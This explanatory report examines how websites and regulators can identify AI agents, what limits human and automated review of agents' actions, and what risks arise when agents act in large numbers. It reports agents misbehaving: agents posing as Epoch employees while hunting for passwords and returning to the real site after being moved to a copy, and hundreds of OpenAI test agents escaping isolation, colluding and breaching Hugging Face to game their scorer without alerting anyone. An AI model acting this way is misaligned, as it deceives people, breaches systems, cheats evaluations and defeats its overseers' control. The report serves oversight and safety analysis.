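Signatures have a larger weakness with self-hosted agents, because they identify only operators who choose to prove who they are. The owner of a self-hosted agent can create a key, but a signature from an unknown key proves only that the same unknown operator has returned, and that operator can make a new key at any time. Most owners won't sign requests at all, and a site can't treat unsigned requests as suspicious because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs either.

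### Telling agents apart by what they do

Sites can also look for signs that operators give unintentionally. Cequence describes traffic on a telephone company's website that appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser while it signed in, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. When a new version of the browser came out, human customers took about two weeks to adopt it. The suspicious traffic went from almost none to about 98% on the new version within 48 hours, apparently because a single operator was updating all the browsers. The company judged the traffic harmless and let it continue.

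In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this approach under controlled conditions. They built a website and sent six agents, three traditional crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) and human visitors to it. Three of the agents (AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern) were open-source frameworks running on a small OpenAI model. The other three were the computer-operating agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All the visitors had the same instructions.

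The site recorded four kinds of evidence: the timing of requests, how each program set up its encrypted connection, the technical headers it sent with each request, and its clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The pages included small tests to bring out differences in behaviour. One button appeared only when the mouse moved over a panel, so a person had to find it with the mouse, but an agent might find it in the page's code. Another page asked a quiz question whose answer buttons had misleading labels in the code, to show whether a visitor relied on the visible text.

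Each agent left its own pattern. AutoGen gave inconsistent information about which browser it was, and Browser Use sent combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't produce. The Claude and Gemini agents had almost identical connections, but the researchers could distinguish them by how they used the mouse and keyboard. A decision tree, a program that sorts cases through a series of simple tests, identified every visitor correctly using all four kinds of evidence.

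The program reached that 100% accuracy on a site the researchers designed, with six agents they had chosen in advance. It also performed much worse early in a visit. After three requests, its F1 score was a little over 60%. This score combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of visitors of each type that it finds, and 100% would be perfect. An agent may need only three requests to read a price or submit a form.

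A small error rate would also matter more on a busy site. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, 10,000 of them from agents, and its software detects every agent but mistakes one human visit in a hundred for an agent. It would flag the 10,000 agent visits and also 9,900 human ones. If the site blocked every visit it flagged, it would block nearly as many human visits as agent visits.

Recognising Browser Use doesn't reveal who is using it, since anyone can download it. The owner of a self-hosted agent can also change its headers and timing once sites learn to recognise them. Behaviour is therefore better for deciding whether to slow or block a session than for finding the person responsible. According to Help Net Security, Cequence similarly advises judging visitors by what they do and saving extra checks for payments and account changes.

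### Forty agents on Epoch's website

Epoch AI had to deal with visiting agents in October 2026. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to problems that didn't exist in FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test, and told them repeatedly never to give up.

On 20 October about 40 of the agents began searching Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and private test records. Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made 36,411 requests to an access point that Epoch had planted for them. In some messages they posed as real Epoch employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the data. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the fullest account.

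Epoch could count the agents' requests, see which files they wanted and read their explanations, but it could not learn who ran them by asking, because they gave false identities. It found out from the operator, Trajectory Labs, which discovered the attacks when it read its agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Trajectory Labs also said that the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch has not verified this independently, as both TecnoAndroid and GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* point out.

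Identifying the operator didn't end the problem. The two organisations moved the test to a copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the real site's address and went back to it. Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents reached no private data. The operator was a research company that kept transcripts and was willing to admit its mistake, but an operator with something to hide would have had no reason to call.

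An agent built on Cairn, an open-source security-testing framework, spent two weeks in late October and early November looking for a way into Perplexity's systems. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reports that the attacker used more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 intermediate addresses, which prevents defenders from recognising an agent by where it comes from. Perplexity's agent platform detected the attack in the company's logs and alerted its security team.

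Perplexity then learned far more than Epoch had, because the attacker had carelessly left more than 10,000 files on the server running the attack open to anyone who found it. Perplexity's staff used the files to identify the framework, follow the agent's reasoning and discover that it had broken into two other companies, which they warned. Help Net Security did not name the attacker in its account. The attacker wanted access to Amazon Bedrock, which sells the use of leading models from several companies. With a stolen account, the attacker could have run agents on those models while the provider's records listed the victim as the user.

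Public records sometimes let researchers identify agents months later. Researchers at Transluce, an AI oversight lab, and elsewhere searched the logs of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats and publishes the results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers linked at least some of these scans to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), reports failed attempts to hack two government sites.

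The Canadian attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June, but Transluce reported them to the Canadian government only on 28 September. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Transluce still couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company. Investigators in such cases depend on the agents having used a service that happens to publish its logs.

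### How many actions people can check

Suppose an organisation does know all its agents and keeps complete logs. Somebody still has to look at them. In IDC's forecast, an average agent performs 217 actions a day. If a reviewer takes one minute per action and works eight hours, or 480 minutes, the number of agents that one person can cover is

480 ÷ 217 ≈ 2.2.

A company with the 150,000 agents that Gartner expects would need about 68,000 reviewers. Agents can work much faster than IDC's average. The 40 agents on Epoch's site made 36,411 requests in three hours, or about 910 each. One person spending a minute on each request would need 15 weeks to check them all.

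Companies can reduce the reviewing load by ignoring low-risk actions. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. If an agent's actions divided the same way and people checked only the other 15%, one reviewer could cover about 15 agents. A company with 150,000 agents would still need about 10,000 reviewers.

Another option is to check a random sample. If reviewers look at 1% of actions, the company above needs only 680 of them. The chance that the sample includes at least one of k harmful actions is

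1 − 0.99^k.

Checking a random 1% of an agent's actions gives a 63% chance of catching a fault that the agent repeats 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching a single harmful action, such as a disastrous payment. The check also usually happens after the action, when the money may already be gone.

A program, often another language model, can score every action and send the suspicious ones to people. The company's agents perform about 32.6 million actions a day. Suppose that one in 100,000 is harmful, and that the program catches 90% of those but flags one harmless action in a thousand. Reviewers would receive about 290 harmful actions and 32,500 false alarms, which 68 people could check in a day. These error rates are invented, and ten times as many false alarms would require about ten times as many reviewers.

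Automation makes review practical, but it has different weaknesses from human review. People who see more than 100 false alarms for each real case may start approving everything. If the checking program is a language model, a web page that misleads the agent might mislead the checker too. People still need to test the program on known cases and decide what it should flag. None of these methods helps when an agent's owner keeps no logs or doesn't share them.

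### What the law covers

Most rules for frontier AI apply to models or to the companies that develop them, so a regulator may know every large model on the market and know nothing about the agents running on them. This is partly because models are easier to count. The European Union's AI Act uses a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks", so a regulator can start from a fairly short list.

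The list is getting longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The first in its data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch expected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment and chip prices, estimated how many models developers would release each year, and assumed that the sizes of their training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as in the past.

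| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The projection dates from May 2025, and the spread between the scenarios shows how uncertain it was. It counts training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model because the second is a further-trained version of the first. Regulators who count each version separately would have a longer list. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many more models or keep raising the threshold.

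Regulators can infer little about the number of agents from the number of models, because one model may run a handful of agents or millions. An agent on a model below the threshold may do more damage than one on a model above it if its owner has given it access to a bank account. Regulators also can't use a threshold to detect when somebody connects an old model to new tools.

The AI Act requires providers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious. This covers an agent that phones a restaurant or chats with a customer. It is much less clear that it covers an agent that only loads web pages, because the agent may not be dealing with a person. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state, which would help an official find the company behind a model, but it doesn't create a register of running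 agents.

Standards for agents were still being developed. Exame reported in October 2026 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had an initiative to research agents' security and ability to work together, and to develop standards and protocols for both. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so a law or a large buyer would still have to require a common format for identifiers before everyone used it.

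Legislators could require the few companies that supply models and computing power to give agents identifiers, keep logs and report serious incidents within a fixed time. Such a deadline might have shortened the Australian agency's twelve-week wait. The law would cover most agents that run on the leading developers' servers, and could cover many self-hosted ones through the models and machines that their owners rent. It would not cover agents that run on an open-weight model and their owner's hardware, so websites would still have to judge those by what they do.

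## Whether many agents acting at once bring risks that one does not

An operator can identify every agent it runs and still misjudge the danger if that danger depends on how many are running. Testing one agent and multiplying the result gives the total risk only if risk grows in proportion to the number of agents. The test will miss any risks that a single agent does not pose. Large numbers could matter in three ways: rare failures become frequent, copies of one model fail together, and agents change what other agents do.

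### Rare failures in large numbers

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in every million tasks. A single agent that completes 20 tasks a day would work for about 137 years, on average, before it did so. If all the agents in use complete 10 million tasks a day, the expected number of harmful actions is

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 a day.

If each task has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, agents doing 1 billion tasks a day will cause about 1,000 failures a day. In this respect, a million agents are a million times as risky as one, though the risk per task is unchanged and the useful work grows by the same factor.

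The people who deal with failures may not be able to keep up, though, because a team that can investigate 10 harmful actions a day can't investigate 1,000. Developers are also unlikely to see such a rare failure before release. A test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including one, and a developer would need about 3 million tasks to have a 95% chance. Customers running 10 million tasks a day would reach 3 million in about seven hours.

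### Copies that fail together

An average of 10 failures a day could mean about 10 every day, or 1,000 on one day in a hundred. Compare 1,000 independent agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, with 1,000 copies of a model that share one flaw. Some outside event, such as a confusing change to a popular website, triggers the flaw on 1% of days and makes every copy fail. The expected number of failures is the same for both groups:

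1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day.

The chance that all the independent agents fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. For the copies it is 1%, or three or four days a year. If a company's staff can take over from 30 failed agents at short notice, they will almost never need more help with the independent agents, but the copies will overwhelm them several times a year. A spare copy of the same model won't help, because it would fail along with the others.

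Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because they get different instructions and their output is partly random. Researchers estimate how similar models are by checking whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public sets of results on multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

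In the smaller group of models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In the larger group, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so models can be expected to agree more often than if they chose at random. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that allows for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and still found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, which casts doubt on the idea that accurate models agree more simply because the questions they still get wrong are unusually hard.

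Kim and colleagues also simulated what shared errors could do to job applicants. Each employer ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers ranked at random, 0.3% of applicants got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these rejections are deserved, since a weak application should do badly everywhere, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to try.

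*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known. The correlation between two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. These figures probably overstate the similarity, because the study measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

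*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) avoids the first problem by recording only whether each agent was right or wrong. Across four families of models, agents running on the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68. If n agents have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents were therefore worth about 1.4. By the same formula, a thousand would be worth about 1.5, so adding more copies gains almost nothing. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, which was no better than the 70.2% that one agent achieved alone. The agents answered only 50 questions, but their errors clearly clustered, with all of them right or all of them wrong more often than chance would produce.

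These studies measure the correlation between models' mistakes on questions. Nobody has measured the same correlation for harmful actions by deployed agents. Correlation within a model family still matters here, because nearly all the deployed agents in the AI Agent Index rely on three families.

### Agents that affect one another

Volume and correlation can cause trouble even if no agent ever meets another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe what can go wrong when agents do meet. They distinguish three types of failure:

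- miscoordination, when agents want the same thing but their actions don't fit together
- conflict, when agents with different goals end up with a result that is worse for them than one they could have agreed on
- collusion, when agents cooperate although people want them to compete or to stay separate.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two models that had to clear the road for emergency vehicles. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each specialised model followed a good rule, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

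One example of conflict is a test in which language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. An example of collusion comes from Germany, where petrol stations began using price-setting software widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. That software was much simpler than a modern agent, and it could have learned that high prices were profitable without anyone intending it to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related danger in which one person controls many agents and makes them appear independent.

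Experiments that vary the number of agents suggest that coordination gets harder as groups grow. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) ran 7,150 trials of a coordination task with groups of 3 to 15 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. If a group of 3 succeeded 90% of the time, a group of 15 would succeed about 77% of the time. Human groups also do worse as they grow, but *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that the effect was often stronger for language models. Some people, but none of the models, kept the same guess throughout a game, which gave the others less to adjust to.

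*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compared groups of 4 and 64 agents in three games where each player can gain by being selfish but everyone loses if all are selfish. Strategies spread by imitation when they scored well. Selfish strategies took over in all three games in the groups of 64, while cooperation partly survived in two of the games in the groups of 4. The agents' starting behaviour was the same, so group size affected whether cooperation survived.

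A theoretical model in *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) uses the biological idea of a critical population. A species whose members do better together grows above this size and dies out below it. If agents collaborate well enough, the model has a similar threshold, and a population above it can grow without any single agent becoming more capable. Real agents may not collaborate that well. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a group from 10 agents to 20 let most AI models complete more tasks in total, but the efficiency of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

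### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents collaborated much more effectively than these experiments suggest. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

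On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal software store that the other agents also used, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

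Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of success. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using such a check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the codes.

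The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents, and many had more than one motive. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

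The agents also organised themselves. One with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of its work. The group developed rules for claiming jobs, pausing work and vetoing plans. Agents near the end of their own tasks ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. But the coordination broke down at times. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no answer and went ahead.

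All three mechanisms contributed. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a small chance of finding the shared store made it likely that some would. About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and two of them separately invented the same system of personal mailboxes. The message board then let each discovery reach everyone. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around a security measure. The chance that at least one finds it is

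1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

whether or not the agents can communicate. If they can't, the average number that can get around the measure is one. If they share what they find, it is about 630.

These agents helped one another, whereas in the games selfishness took over in large groups. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and those on the message board were all looking for a way to fool the scorer. Hammond and colleagues' term for this is collusion, and agents that are good at the cooperation developers want may also be good at colluding.

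The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motive. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents they investigated. They warn that the model made mistakes and may have presented the agents' motives too charitably or exaggerated how well they coordinated.

### How typical the incident was

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, describes it as "a major warning shot".

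Good evidence supports OpenAI's reading. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents could become more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when it gave them the software and instructions it uses in its products.

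The conditions were more common than the word "outlier" suggests. OpenAI's agents had started leaving one another notes during training in May, and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication increased as training went on. On 5 July OpenAI took the software store offline because agents had broken into it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board the next day. Ordinary customers also set impossible tasks, such as finding a file that no longer exists. A hundredfold reduction in the rate of break-ins is valuable, but the expected number of break-ins would stay the same if the number of agents also rose a hundredfold.

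Most deployed agents have much less freedom than the ones in this test. Pan and colleagues found that many stop for human input after ten steps or fewer, and Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often tightly controlled. An agent that can read only one folder of invoices, and needs approval for every payment, can't do much harm alone or join a distant attack. For agents like these, volume and correlation matter more than interaction. But a company can't assume its agents are isolated just because it designed them to be, since OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents.

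### Agents as checks on one another

Having many agents can also make them safer if some check the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared several ways of organising agents and found that systems with a verification step contained errors better than agents working independently. Some checking also happened in the Hugging Face incident, when an agent asked the board whether it could use a compromised account to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as a form of deception, and the first dropped it.

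How much a second checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, as in the forecasting study, the figure is

0.1² + 0.68 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 7%.

The second checker then catches less than a third of what the first one misses, whereas an independent checker would catch nine-tenths. Using a model from another developer should help, but the similarity between leading models limits the gain.

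Agents may also persuade one another of the wrong answer. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) studied groups of three agents solving reasoning problems together. In about 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the task, agents followed peers who were wrong. Groups of five did hardly better. A checker is therefore more useful if it judges an action before it sees the other agents' arguments, and it also needs a way to reach a person. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident noticed a serious breach but saw no easy way to report it, and they didn't look for one.

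### What incidents per agent-hour would show

The Hugging Face incident can't be used to estimate how often agents in general fail this way. The 1,200 agents on the board were between 1% and 6% of the "tens of thousands" in the test, but their failures were not independent, because each new arrival found a group already at work. The test also made failure more likely by giving agents impossible tasks and removing their safeguards.

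A useful rate would be the number of incidents per agent-hour, where an agent-hour is one agent running for one hour. An operator with 30,000 agents running around the clock accumulates 720,000 agent-hours a day. If operators published this rate for groups of different sizes, along with the number of agents involved in each incident, researchers could start to tell the mechanisms apart.

| Main mechanism | Incidents per agent-hour as agents increase | Agents involved in an incident |
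|---|---|---|
| Volume | Stay about the same | Usually one |
| Correlation | Average failures stay the same, but come in bursts | Many on the same model, without contact |
| Interaction | Change with the size of the group | Several that exchanged messages or shared a resource |

The comparison would have to account for the agents' tasks, since a company might give its hardest tasks to its largest groups. According to The Decoder, METR has listed what an investigation should establish about an incident, including which models and safeguards were involved and whether copies of a model colluded. These facts would help classify incidents, but calculating a rate also requires records of all the hours without incidents.

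A long record without incidents would be more reassuring about independent failures than about failures that spread between agents. In 30 days, those 30,000 agents would run for 21.6 million hours. If they had no serious incidents and their failures were independent, a standard statistical rule would put the incident rate below about one in 7 million hours, with 95% confidence. If failures can spread, the hours aren't independent, and the record is closer to one month's observation of a single group. Estimating the risk of spreading failures would take records from many groups, including some whose agents could communicate and some whose agents could not.
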